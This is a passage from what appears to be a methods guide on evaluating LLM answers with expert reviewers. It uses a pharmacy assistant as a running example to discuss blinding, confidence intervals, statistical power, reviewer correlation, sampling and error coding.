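*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026) compared blinded and unblinded ratings at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel. In the first stage, five physicians each took five dilemmas from their own practice to GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and OpenEvidence, a system built for medicine. They could ask each model up to ten questions per dilemma before rating its final answer. This gave 75 ratings by physicians who knew which model had written the answer.

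In the second stage, each physician sent five new dilemmas to the researchers, who put them to the same three models. For each dilemma, the physician received three AI answers and one that a researcher had prepared without AI, all similar in layout, length and style. This time the physicians rated the answers without knowing their source, which gave another 75 ratings of AI answers.

The median rating was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages, with p = 0.90, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large nine times in ten. The two stages differed in more than blinding, so we can't conclude from this result that blinding had no effect.

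The two stages used different dilemmas, and different people entered them. A physician who knows the patient can ask a follow-up question when an answer misses the point, while a researcher has only the written dilemma. The answers in the blinded stage also cited more sources in total (1,091, against 253 in the unblinded stage), but a smaller share of those sources were relevant (86% against 99%).

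Two opposite effects could also have cancelled out. The researchers had expected physicians to be more satisfied with answers they had obtained themselves. If they were, but also marked answers down for coming from AI, the ratings in the two stages could have matched even though the source mattered. The blinding was also weak. The physicians knew that only one of the four answers came from a person, so they could assume any answer was AI-written and be right three times out of four.

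The study was also too small to detect the label effects that other researchers have found. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.52 points if the standard deviation of the ratings was 1, or 0.26 points if it was 0.5. Most of the differences in the label experiments were smaller than both. A better test would show physicians identical answers and reveal the source of a random half of them.

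The researchers checked whether each cited source existed and found that o1 had invented 65% of its citations and OpenEvidence none. Yet the physicians were about as satisfied with o1 as with OpenEvidence. In both stages, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to citation quality.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. The rating form may also have contributed. Its eight statements covered qualities such as reliability, clarity and professional writing, but none mentioned citations. The physicians, like the rheumatologists who missed unsupported claims in the consent texts, had little reason to check them. Blinding can't solve this problem, so the pharmacy manager should assign someone specifically to check citations.

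### Can reviewers guess the source?

Patwardhan and colleagues deleted the models' names from the file names in *GDPval*, but they acknowledge that experts may still have recognised some of the work by its style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers left the style alone because they wanted to test the work as the models had produced it. An expert eager to please OpenAI, which ran the study, could have favoured work that looked like OpenAI's. But Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, got the best result, so any such favouritism wasn't strong enough to put an OpenAI model first.

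In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the blinding failed almost completely. The investigators had removed sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence", but two of the three raters still identified all 70 chatbot answers and the third identified 69. Length was an obvious clue, since the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. The raters also saw the two answers to each query together, so recognising one was enough to identify both. The investigators suggest that the raters' experience with chatbots may also have helped.

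Experience with LLMs isn't always enough to recognise their writing, however. All of Akpinar and colleagues' readers had used LLMs, and 71% described their knowledge of them as good or in-depth. Those who had to guess were right about 35 of 98 abstracts, when random guessing among three options would give about 33. They recognised only 3 of the 33 fully generated abstracts. One reader attributed "unnecessarily complicated phrases" to an LLM when a person had written them.

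Specialists did little better with urology abstracts. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had three models each write new abstracts for 15 published studies. Eight urologists then read these 45 abstracts and the 15 originals. They recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts, from 40.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 56.8% of GPT-5.5's. Confident reviewers were no more accurate than hesitant ones, and reviewers agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict.

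The kind of text probably explains much of the difference between these results. An abstract has a set structure and an expected length, so a person and a model have little room to differ. A free answer to a drug query can be one line or a page. The pharmacy's answers are more like these free answers, so the manager's reviewers will probably recognise many of them unless she controls the length.

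### How much does a leak matter?

In a study by Olsson (2026), two ear, nose and throat specialists judged appraisals of 12 clinical trials. Medical students had written some alone and some with GPT-4o's help, and GPT-4o had written others by itself. The specialists detected AI involvement in about 56% of the AI-assisted appraisals and 58% of those by GPT-4o alone.

Whether this is a serious leak depends on how often the specialists suspected AI in appraisals that students had written alone. If that rate was also 57%, their guesses were no better than chance. If it was only 10%, they could recognise AI fairly well.

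A simple model shows how the two rates combine. Suppose a reviewer takes *d* points off any answer she believes came from AI. The assistant's answers lose *d* multiplied by the share that she correctly suspects, and the human answers lose *d* multiplied by the share that she wrongly suspects. The comparison is therefore unfair to the assistant by:

bias = *d* × (share of AI answers taken for AI − share of human answers taken for AI)

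Hack and colleagues' urologists judged 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 37.6% of the human ones to be AI-written, a gap of about 12 percentage points. If *d* is 0.25, as it was for the label on ChatGPT's health answers, the resulting bias is 0.03 points. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the gap was close to 100 percentage points, so the bias would be close to the full 0.25 points. The raters' median quality score was 5 for the physicians' answers and 2 for the chatbot's. To produce that difference, their hostility to AI would have had to be about twelve times as strong as the lay readers', so the failed blinding weakens the study but probably doesn't explain the result.

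The penalty may also vary between answers. According to a study cited in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, reviewers in real peer review gave weak papers lower ratings if they contained text that a detector attributed to an LLM, but didn't do the same to strong papers. The weak papers with AI text may have been worse than the other weak papers. But if the AI text did lower their ratings, a leak would matter most for borderline answers, which reviewers already find hard to judge.

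The manager can't work out the size of the penalty from reviewers' guesses about the source. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 mental health clinicians read replies to letters in a Swedish newspaper's advice column, some by the column's experts and some by GPT-4. The clinicians guessed the source correctly only 45% of the time. Yet for scientific quality, they gave an average of 2.93 out of 5 to replies they believed were AI-written and 3.75 to replies they attributed to an expert.

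This gap of 0.82 points is much larger than any that the labels produced on a five-point scale. Some clinicians may have disliked a reply because they thought a machine had written it, and others may have guessed this because they disliked the reply. Randomly assigned labels rule out the second explanation, but guesses don't.

### What it costs to hide the source

The easiest remedy is to put all the answers in the same format. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* describes a cautious version of this, applied to 90 answers about recovery from back surgery. One researcher gave the answers the same font, spacing and heading style but kept every word, list and paragraph break, and a colleague checked the results against the originals. This removes the most superficial clues but leaves the length, the lists and the phrasing.

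Going further can damage the answer. Franke Föyen and colleagues removed bullet points from the AI's replies because they might have revealed the source. That does little harm in an advice column, but for a patient taking a steroid in doses that fall every three days, a table of dates and doses is safer than a paragraph containing the same numbers. If the manager turns the table into prose to protect the blinding, her pharmacists may reject an answer that would have served the patient well.

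Rewriting the assistant's answers changes what the study tests. If a researcher shortens them and removes stock phrases, the pharmacists are judging the researcher's editing as well as the assistant's work. The law study avoided this by putting its length and style limits in the prompt, but its result then applies to models given those instructions. This is acceptable if the pharmacy will use the same prompt. Otherwise, the manager could have reviewers compare the matched versions and then separately judge whether the original answers are fit to send.

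She can also leave the style of the answers unchanged and ask reviewers to guess the sources, to measure how often they can identify them. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for finding bias in studies of medical chatbots, recommends asking evaluators whether they could tell the sources apart, since removing names may not be enough to blind them. Guessing first could influence the scores, so *Can AI Write MCQs?*, a comparison of exam questions by ChatGPT and by nursing teachers, asked for guesses only after reviewers had finished rating quality.

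Suppose the pharmacists attribute 70 of the assistant's 100 answers to AI, and 30 of their colleagues' 100. With that gap of 40 percentage points, a penalty of 0.25 points for answers believed to be from AI would produce a bias of 0.1 points. That could explain a difference of 0.1 between the two sources but not one of 0.8. The manager should also ask for the reason behind each guess, because "it uses headings" suggests that the formatting revealed the source, while "the dose is wrong" suggests that the pharmacist judged the answer before guessing who wrote it.

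Discarding the answers whose source the reviewers guessed correctly could create a new bias. If pharmacists tend to attribute bad answers to AI, this would remove the assistant's worst answers and make the assistant look better than it is.

### Biases that blinding leaves in place

**Length and fluency** still affect reviewers who don't know who wrote an answer. Matching the length of the answers, or comparing only answers of similar length, helps reduce the effect of length. For fluency, the form should have separate ratings for factual accuracy and clarity, so that reviewers can reward clear writing without also calling the answer correct. The raters in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* scored language separately, and one of them gave the chatbot and the physicians the same median score for language but very different medians for information.

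**Order** matters both within a pair and across a session. An average answer may seem excellent after a terrible one. The urologists and the nursing reviewers saw their material in a random sequence, but everyone within a study saw the same sequence. An answer in a favorable position therefore had an advantage with every reviewer, and adding reviewers wouldn't have cancelled it. Haverals and Martin did better by shuffling the sequence for each participant, as well as the left and right positions within each pair.

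**Fatigue** is harder to avoid in a large study. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers each scored all 6,600 answers, which would take 110 hours per reviewer at one minute per answer. The researchers argue that the volume made it hard to recognise individual models, but the reviewers also had thousands of chances to learn each model's habits. Asking them to guess which model wrote each answer would have been better evidence of whether the blinding held.

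Akpinar and colleagues found no change in ratings over three tasks lasting about an hour in total, so this result applies only to short sessions. The manager should limit each session to about an hour and shuffle the answers so that tiredness affects both sources equally. She can also repeat a few early answers near the end to see whether the verdicts change.

**Familiarity with one kind of work** can influence reviewers even if they never try to identify the author. Pharmacists trained in the same department may all begin with the interaction and end with the monitoring advice, and may find an answer in another order less competent. They may also recognise a colleague's phrasing. In the Swedish study, one columnist had written four of the six expert replies, so clinicians who read the newspaper might have recognised the style. The manager should never show pharmacists their own answers and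 should recruit at least some reviewers from another hospital.

**The choice of queries** can decide the result even when reviewers are blinded. A supplier that knows its assistant is good at side effects but poor at dose calculations could offer a hundred queries about side effects, and even perfectly blinded pharmacists would give the assistant excellent marks. Ye and colleagues put the source of the questions first on their checklist and ask whether the questions reflect the study's purpose. If the manager can't draw the queries at random from her records, someone with no stake in the result should fix the list before anyone sees an answer.

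The same separation of roles reduces reviewers' wish to please, which blinding only partly removes. In the back surgery study, the raters didn't know the hypothesis, hadn't chosen the questions and hadn't co-written the paper. The pharmacy manager can't easily hide the purpose of her study from her own staff, but she can avoid telling them which result she hopes for and have someone else collect their anonymous forms.

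## What can one hundred queries show?

Studies with expert reviewers often stop near one hundred queries because expert time is expensive. If each judgment takes 45 minutes, three pharmacists who all judge the answers to 100 queries need 225 hours in total, or about six weeks of one person's full-time work. For 1,000 queries, they would need 2,250 hours, which is more than a pharmacist works in a year. The 45 minutes is an assumption, and real times vary widely. The law professors took about 45 seconds to compare two short answers, while annotators at the Allen Institute for AI needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three long reports.

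Specialised tests in other fields also often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task, according to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). The paper mentions a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and a mathematics test for which more than 60 mathematicians produced only about 300 problems.

### The range around 78 out of 100

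The pharmacists in the running example accepted 78 of the assistant's 100 answers after discussion. Another random sample of 100 queries from the same records would probably give a slightly different number, so the manager should report a range as well as the 78%. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval. If many studies each computed one, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works well for samples of this size:

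(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of queries, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.78 and n = 100, the part before the ± sign is 0.799, the part after it is 0.083, and the divisor is 1.038, so the interval runs from 69% to 85%.

That is precise enough for some decisions. If the supplier claimed that pharmacists would accept 90% of the drafts, 78 acceptances would be good evidence against the claim. But if the manager had decided to buy the assistant only if the true rate was at least 70%, the result would fall just short of showing that it was. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many queries. With 400 queries, an acceptance rate of 78% would give a range of 74% to 82%, but the test would take 900 hours.

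Many studies use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in Bowyer and colleagues' title). The theorem implies that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. For 78 out of 100, the simpler formula gives 70% to 86%, which is close to Wilson's range. But the simpler formula fails when nearly all the answers pass or nearly all fail. If the pharmacists accepted all 100 answers, it would give a range of 100% to 100%, wrongly implying certainty that the assistant never fails, while Wilson's formula would give 96% to 100%. With 97 acceptances, the simpler formula's range would extend above 100%.

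Bowyer and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sample sizes. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the simpler formula's "95%" intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller samples they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the study's results, were also too narrow.

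Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method treats every possible acceptance rate as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the results. For the pharmacy, it also gives 69% to 85%. They accept that the simpler formula is usually fine for thousands of questions, but they don't name a sample size at which it becomes safe. Their simulation included many true rates close to 0% or 100%, where the simpler formula is least accurate. For a rate near 78%, the choice of formula matters much less than the number of queries.

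### When no harmful answer appears

Suppose the pharmacists find no harmful answer among the 100. The manager can't conclude that the assistant never gives one. If 3% of its answers were harmful, a randomly chosen answer would be harmless with probability 0.97, and all 100 would be harmless with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A true rate of 3% is therefore just about compatible with a clean result. The general version is the **rule of three**: after n answers without a single case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. (Wilson's formula gives 3.7% for the same result, mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

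| True rate of the error | Chance of seeing it at least once in 100 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | about 100 |
| 1% | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |

If the pharmacy sends 200 answers a day, a rate of 3% means six harmful answers a day. A rate of 0.1% means one every five days, and nine out of ten studies with 100 queries would find no harmful answers at that rate. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers, all of them harmless. If three reviewers each spent 45 minutes on every answer, they would need a combined 6,750 hours.

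Finding one harmful answer in 100 doesn't give the manager a useful estimate of the rate either, because the interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. One case still shows that the error can happen, and she may learn how to prevent it by reading the answer.

The rule of three also applies only to harm that the reviewers notice. If they miss half of the harmful answers, finding none in one hundred is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. Such misses are plausible, since the rheumatologists in the study of consent texts overlooked unsupported claims that two other physicians found.

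### Comparing two assistants

Suppose the manager wants to choose between assistants X and Y. Her pharmacists compare their answers to 100 queries, and X wins 60. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 5.7% of the time (p = 0.057). This just misses the conventional 5% threshold, while 61 wins would pass with p = 0.035, even though one extra win adds little evidence. A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of plausible values for X's true win rate, here about 50% to 69%.

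**Power** is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a true win rate of p, the approximate number of queries needed is:

n = (0.98 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 0.98 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.842 from the target of 80% power.

| True win rate | Queries needed for 80% power | Chance that 100 queries detect it |
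|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 98% |
| 60% | 194 | 46% |
| 55% | 783 | 13% |

One hundred queries are plenty if X is much better than Y, but if X would win 60% of the time, the study is slightly more likely to miss the difference than to find it. Small studies can also exaggerate differences. X needs to win at least 61 of the 100 queries to reach statistical significance, so if its true win rate is 55%, any study that finds it significantly better will overstate its advantage.

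The manager could instead ask the pharmacists to judge each answer acceptable or not. Suppose they accept 78 of X's answers and 70 of Y's. If the assistants had answered different sets of 100 queries, the interval for the difference would run from −4 to 20 percentage points. If the assistants answered the same 100, she can compare them query by query. Suppose both answers were acceptable for 66 queries, only X's for 12, only Y's for 4, and neither for 18. The simple formula for paired results then gives an interval from just above 0 to 16 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a hard query tends to lower both assistants' results and so affects the difference less.

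But an exact test of the 12 queries against the 4 gives p = 0.077, so the simple interval makes the evidence look a little stronger than it is. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons and found that every non-Bayesian method they tried did badly in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing.

### How many human judgments are enough?

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) argues that inconclusive comparisons often result from too few judgments, and that researchers shouldn't report them as evidence that two models are equally good. The argument depends on the preference margin, which is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. A win rate of 56% is a margin of 0.06. The information in a single judgment is roughly proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments required.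 For 90% power, Lee gives the approximation n = 2.63 / margin². A margin of 0.10 needs about 263 judgments and a margin of 0.05 about 1,050. These numbers are higher than those in the table above mainly because the table uses 80% power.

Lee then examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena that each had at least 200 votes with a winner. Six of the pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which would take about 500 judgments to detect.

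These results are more encouraging for small studies than the paper's abstract, which describes most comparisons as having small margins. The median margin across all 34 pairs was 0.32, and Lee's formula requires only 26 judgments to detect that. Lee attributes the large median partly to selection, since pairs with a clear winner tended to collect more votes. The votes also came from the public, and experts' preferences might be stronger or weaker. Two versions of the same assistant will probably differ by a small margin, but a few dozen queries may be enough to tell a good assistant from a poor one.

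Concentrating on the most revealing queries can save time only when a few types of prompt account for most of the difference between two models. Lee proves that if the difference is spread evenly over all types, no way of allocating judgments does substantially better than following the usual mix. Lee also tested a two-stage method that first screens every type and then uses the remaining judgments on those with the largest differences. On existing judgments from MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts, the method raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%. It didn't help on Arena data.

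Lee also argues that a curated set of prompts makes differences easier to detect, because preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Arena as in MT-Bench. The margins don't clearly support this. The median margin was 0.32 across 34 pairs in Arena and 0.29 across 15 pairs in MT-Bench, and 18% of the Arena pairs and 20% of the MT-Bench pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. These samples are too small to settle the question. Even if curated prompts do produce larger margins, the difference the manager measures on them could be smaller on her patients' queries.

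The paper recommends running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, estimating the margin and then calculating how many judgments the full study needs. In its example, a model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, so the full study would need 731 judgments. But the 95% interval for 56% of 50 runs from 42% to 69%. If the true rate is 69%, about 75 judgments would be enough, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to find. A pilot can reveal a huge difference, but it can't reliably measure a small one. The manager would do better to decide what difference would change her choice. If she would switch assistants only for a win rate of at least 60%, she should plan for 194 queries.

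She should also allow for ties, which Lee discards. In Arena, voters declared ties in a median of 11% of comparisons per pair of models, and 21% for pairs with small margins. If pharmacists declared ties 21% of the time, she would need about 246 queries to get 194 with a winner.

Ranking several systems can take far more judgments. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven systems that read text aloud in Indian languages. When they tested smaller samples, they needed 100 to 200 raters and about 1,000 sentences to reproduce the full ranking of five or seven systems almost exactly. The ranking stabilised with a smaller sample than the scores did, so they still advise caution about small gaps between neighbouring systems at that size. Speech varies in ways that written answers don't, so the pharmacy's numbers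 would differ.

### Why three reviewers don't triple the sample

If three pharmacists judge all 100 answers, the manager has 300 verdicts. It is tempting to enter n = 300 into Wilson's formula, which would narrow the range around 78% to 73% to 82%. But when an answer contains an obvious error, all three will probably reject it, so their verdicts partly repeat one another. The **design effect** measures how much information this repetition costs:

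design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of verdicts per query, and the correlation measures how similar verdicts on the same query are. With three pharmacists and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.6, or 2.2, so the 300 verdicts are equivalent to about 300 / 2.2, or 136, independent ones. If the pharmacists always agreed, the 300 verdicts would be equivalent to only 100. If their verdicts on the same answer were no more alike than verdicts on different answers, all 300 would count as independent, but we could learn nothing about the answers from them.

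With 136 independent verdicts, the interval around 78% runs from 70% to 84%. The second and third reviewers added 150 hours of work and narrowed it by only about two percentage points. Spending the same 225 hours on 300 different queries with one reviewer each would give a more precise estimate, but then the manager couldn't measure agreement, and nobody would catch an error that a reviewer missed. A reasonable compromise is 240 queries, with a second pharmacist judging 60 of them.

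The design effect for queries doesn't account for some reviewers being more lenient than others. In the HealthBench data, physicians' leniency had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. If pharmacists differ as much, the average leniency of a panel of three will typically be about four points away from the profession's average, which is as large as the typical error from drawing only 100 queries. The manager's interval therefore describes what her three pharmacists would accept, and another three might have a different standard.

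The law study had many more verdicts per query, with 2,918 comparisons covering only 40 questions, or about 73 each. If the correlation between comparisons on the same question were 0.1, the design effect would be 8.2, and the comparisons would be equivalent to about 356 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2 they would be equivalent to about 190, and with perfect correlation only 40.

The study's main result would hold even then. Salinas and colleagues report an average AI win rate of 75.3%, and with 40 independent results the interval would run from 60% to 86%, entirely above 50%. The finding that the AI's advantage was similar for all four kinds of question is less certain, because there were only ten questions of each kind.

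One remedy is to compute the bootstrap interval by resampling whole queries instead of single verdicts, so that all the verdicts on a query stay together. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) does this for its blinded comparisons of four systems.

### One hundred queries from ten sources

Queries can also resemble one another. If the manager's 100 queries came from ten patients who each wrote ten times, or from ten questions that a colleague had reworded, she would have much less information than she thought.

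*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect using a small mathematics model and a benchmark with many variants of each school problem. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score across samples was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template samples contained the true score only 51% of the time.

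The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, so the design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7. One hundred such problems therefore give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Adding variants hardly helps. Qiu calculates that going from five to ten variants per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The problem was much milder for a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, where the typical correlation was under 0.04. Forty tasks from only two of those projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random from the whole set. The manager can't know in advance which of these cases her queries resemble. She could estimate the correlation from an earlier evaluation, or avoid most of the problem by taking no more than one query per patient and removing near-duplicates.

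### Two published intervals

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), Thomas, Shum and colleagues used an LLM judge to grade free-text answers about the rules for shipping dangerous goods by sea. A wrong answer about storage can cause a fire or an explosion. To check the judge, they had it score 90 answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, which gave 450 scores. Two specialists then reviewed the same random sample of 100 scores. One broadly agreed with 74 of them (interval 65% to 82%), and the other with 71 (interval 61% to 79%).

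These figures show how often a specialist accepted the judge's scores, not the share of good answers. The intervals match Wilson's formula for 100 independent results, but the 100 scores weren't fully independent. A random draw of 100 scores would be expected to include only about 65 different answers, and one misreading of an answer could have led to bad scores for several of its qualities. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat greater. Thomas and colleagues take the results as support for the judge's reliability, but even by the published interval, the first specialist might object to anywhere from 18% to 35% of the judge's scores.

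The second example has fewer items. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge because they wanted thousands of comparisons between AI-generated research ideas and reports, which they considered too many for experts. They checked the judge on ten pairs of research reports, each judged by five experts. It agreed with 68% of the 50 expert verdicts, with an interval of 54% to 80%.

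Artiles and colleagues point out that the judge agreed with experts more often than two experts agreed with each other (58% of the time). But 58% lies well inside the judge's interval, so the judge may have been no closer to the experts than another expert would be. The judge also matched the majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs, but the Wilson interval for that rate runs from 49% to 94%, which is compatible with both a nearly perfect judge and one that guesses at random.

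They computed the 54% to 80% interval by resampling whole pairs, correctly, because the five verdicts on each pair were related. But with only ten pairs, the interval may be too narrow. When Qiu resampled ten templates in the same way, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Spreading the original 50 verdicts over more pairs would have helped, but recruiting 50 more experts for the same ten pairs wouldn't have solved the problem.

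### Queries that don't represent real use

All these formulas describe the error from drawing a limited number of queries at random, and they can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. If the manager's 100 queries are neater than those her patients send, 10,000 equally neat queries would give her a very precise estimate of how well the assistant answers neat queries, which may differ from how well it answers her patients.

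The maritime benchmark has 1,678 questions, most of them from a training course for people who handle dangerous goods. The best model scored 95.8% on the multiple-choice section, above an estimated 83.8% for human trainees. But Thomas and colleagues warn that real queries are messier and often ambiguous. They can depend on facts missing from the rule book, such as how a container is packed or what a port can accept. A high score on well-formed, separate questions therefore doesn't show that a model can handle a shipment.

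The pharmacy has records of real queries, so its manager can choose how to sample them. Suppose 40% are about doses, 35% about interactions, 22% about storage and 3% about pregnancy.

A **random sample** is the simplest choice, and the formulas for intervals and power apply to it directly. But if the sample includes only three queries on pregnancy and the pharmacists accept two of the answers, the interval for the acceptance rate on that topic will run from 21% to 94%.

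A **stratified sample** contains a fixed number of queries of each type, chosen at random within that type. If the manager keeps the usual proportions, she avoids an unlucky mix but still gets only three queries on pregnancy. If she takes 25 of each type, she learns more about the rare ones. Suppose the pharmacists accept 20 answers on doses, 19 on interactions, 24 on storage and 13 on pregnancy. The interval for the pregnancy acceptance rate is still wide, at 33% to 70%, but it is enough to show that the assistant shouldn't handle these queries without a pharmacist.

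In total, they accepted 76 of the 100. Weighted by each type's share of real queries, the overall rate is higher:

0.40 × 80% + 0.35 × 76% + 0.22 × 96% + 0.03 × 52% ≈ 81%

The weights matter in real benchmarks too. When Qiu gave each eligible software project an equal chance of selection, regardless of how many tasks it had, the average score came out three to four percentage points too low. Equal groups also widen the margin of error. It is about nine points around the pharmacy's 81%, compared with about eight for a random sample of the same size, because the manager used a quarter of her queries on a type that patients rarely ask about.

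The manager can't estimate the assistant's overall pass rate from a hand-picked sample. If she chooses 100 queries that she thinks are difficult and the assistant passes 60, its pass rate on ordinary queries could be 70% or 95%. The sample is still useful for finding weaknesses, since ten carefully chosen queries about dangerous drug combinations may reveal more about that risk than 100 random queries, most of which don't involve such a combination. She should report hand-picked and random samples separately and give a confidence interval for the overall pass rate only from the random one.

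Even a perfect random sample represents only the records it came from. Queries from January will include too many about flu and too few about hay fever, so she should draw from a whole year. Patients may also write differently to an assistant than to a pharmacist. They may ask shorter questions because they expect a quick reply, or mention something they would be embarrassed to tell a person. She can't learn from the old records how the assistant handles such queries, so she should draw a new sample after it has been in use for a few months.

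## When is a small qualitative study enough?

A qualitative study describes the kinds of error an assistant makes and experts' reasons for rejecting its answers. It can be much smaller than a study that measures a rate or compares two similar systems.

A small study can be enough to show that an error is possible. If the assistant tells one patient to take methotrexate every day, the pharmacy manager knows it can make this mistake. Pharmacists' written reasons also explain why they reject answers, and can reveal criteria missing from the form. For example, a pharmacist might write, "correct, but she sounds frightened and should have our phone number."

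A few answers can settle a choice if one system is plainly unusable. If the pharmacists read answers to ten randomly drawn queries and reject eight, the 95% interval for the rejection rate runs from 49% to 94%. Even at the low end, they would have to rewrite about half the drafts. In the pharmacotherapy study of ChatGPT 3.5, the most senior rater preferred the physician's answer for all 70 queries. He could have stopped after ten, because if the two sources were equally good, one of them would win all ten comparisons in only about one in 500 studies.

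A small study can't measure the rate of rare harm or show that an error never occurs, since even 100 answers will usually miss an error that happens once in a thousand. It also can't rank two similar assistants or compare subgroups. If pharmacists find four wrong doses in the answers to twelve queries about children and two in the answers to twelve about adults, the difference could easily be due to chance.

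### Sorting the reasons for 22 rejections

The usual method comes from interview research. In **open coding**, readers write a short note on each case in their own words. In **axial coding**, they group the notes into types. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend both steps to teams that build products with language models. They suggest that teams begin by noting only the first failure in each case, because one error can cause others. For example, an answer that confuses two drugs will probably get the dose wrong too.

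After discussion, the pharmacists in the running example had rejected 22 of the assistant's 100 answers. Each had written a reason with every verdict. Two of them now read the rejections in random order, sort the reasons separately, and compare their types after every few cases. They end up with seven:

| Type of error | Example of a pharmacist's reason | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a detail the patient gave | "He says he has a stomach ulcer, and it suggests ibuprofen." | 6 |
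| Missed an interaction | "Says clarithromycin is fine with simvastatin." | 4 |
| Failed to ask for a missing detail | "The dose depends on the child's weight. It never asks." | 4 |
| Left out a warning | "New rash on lamotrigine. She needs to be seen today." | 3 |
| Wrong dose | "This adds up to 5 g of paracetamol a day." | 2 |
| Instruction the patient could misread | "'Two tablets twice': twice a day, or twice in total?" | 2 |
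| Wrong product | "This is a foreign brand with the same name and a different drug in it." | 1 |

The types of error matter more to the manager than the total, because they need different fixes. She could tell the assistant to ask for a child's weight, but she might have to restrict it to a list of products sold in her country to prevent the last error. The counts of each type are less useful. Since the queries were a random sample, she can estimate that the assistant ignores a detail in 6% of its answers and misses an interaction in 4%, but the intervals (3% to 12% and 2% to 10%) overlap so much that either error could be more common.

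The pharmacists completed their list of seven types while reviewing the answers. They first put answers 3 and 5 under "incomplete". At answer 8 they saw that some incomplete answers should have asked a question while others should have given a warning, so they split the type and re-sorted the earlier answers.

| Rejected answers read | What changed | Types so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Ignored detail, missed interaction and "incomplete" appear | 3 |
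| 6–10 | "Incomplete" splits in two, and the first wrong dose appears | 5 |
| 11–15 | First instruction that a patient could misread | 6 |
| 16–20 | Wrong product, at answer 17 | 7 |
| 21–22 | Nothing new | 7 |

Readers normally stop when new cases no longer reveal new types, but they need a rule for deciding when that has happened. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a rule by Francis and colleagues, in which researchers set the size of a first batch in advance, such as ten interviews, and then continue until a set number in a row, such as three, add nothing new. Under that rule, the pharmacists would have stopped at answer 15, two answers before the foreign brand, which may be the most dangerous error on the list.

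An estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good would have shown the pharmacists that they might still find new types of problem. The chance that the next case will show a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases read. After 15 answers, the pharmacists had seen two types exactly once, a wrong dose and an ambiguous instruction, so the chance was about 2/15, or 13%. After 22 answers, only one type had appeared exactly once, so the chance was about 1/22, or 5%. They stopped there only because they had run out of rejected answers, and finding another 22 would take about 100 more queries.

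### What experts found in 68 answers about their own papers

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) used this method on a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, so they could judge the answers without looking anything up. They commented on each answer and coded their own comments. The system's developer coded all 68 sets of comments separately.

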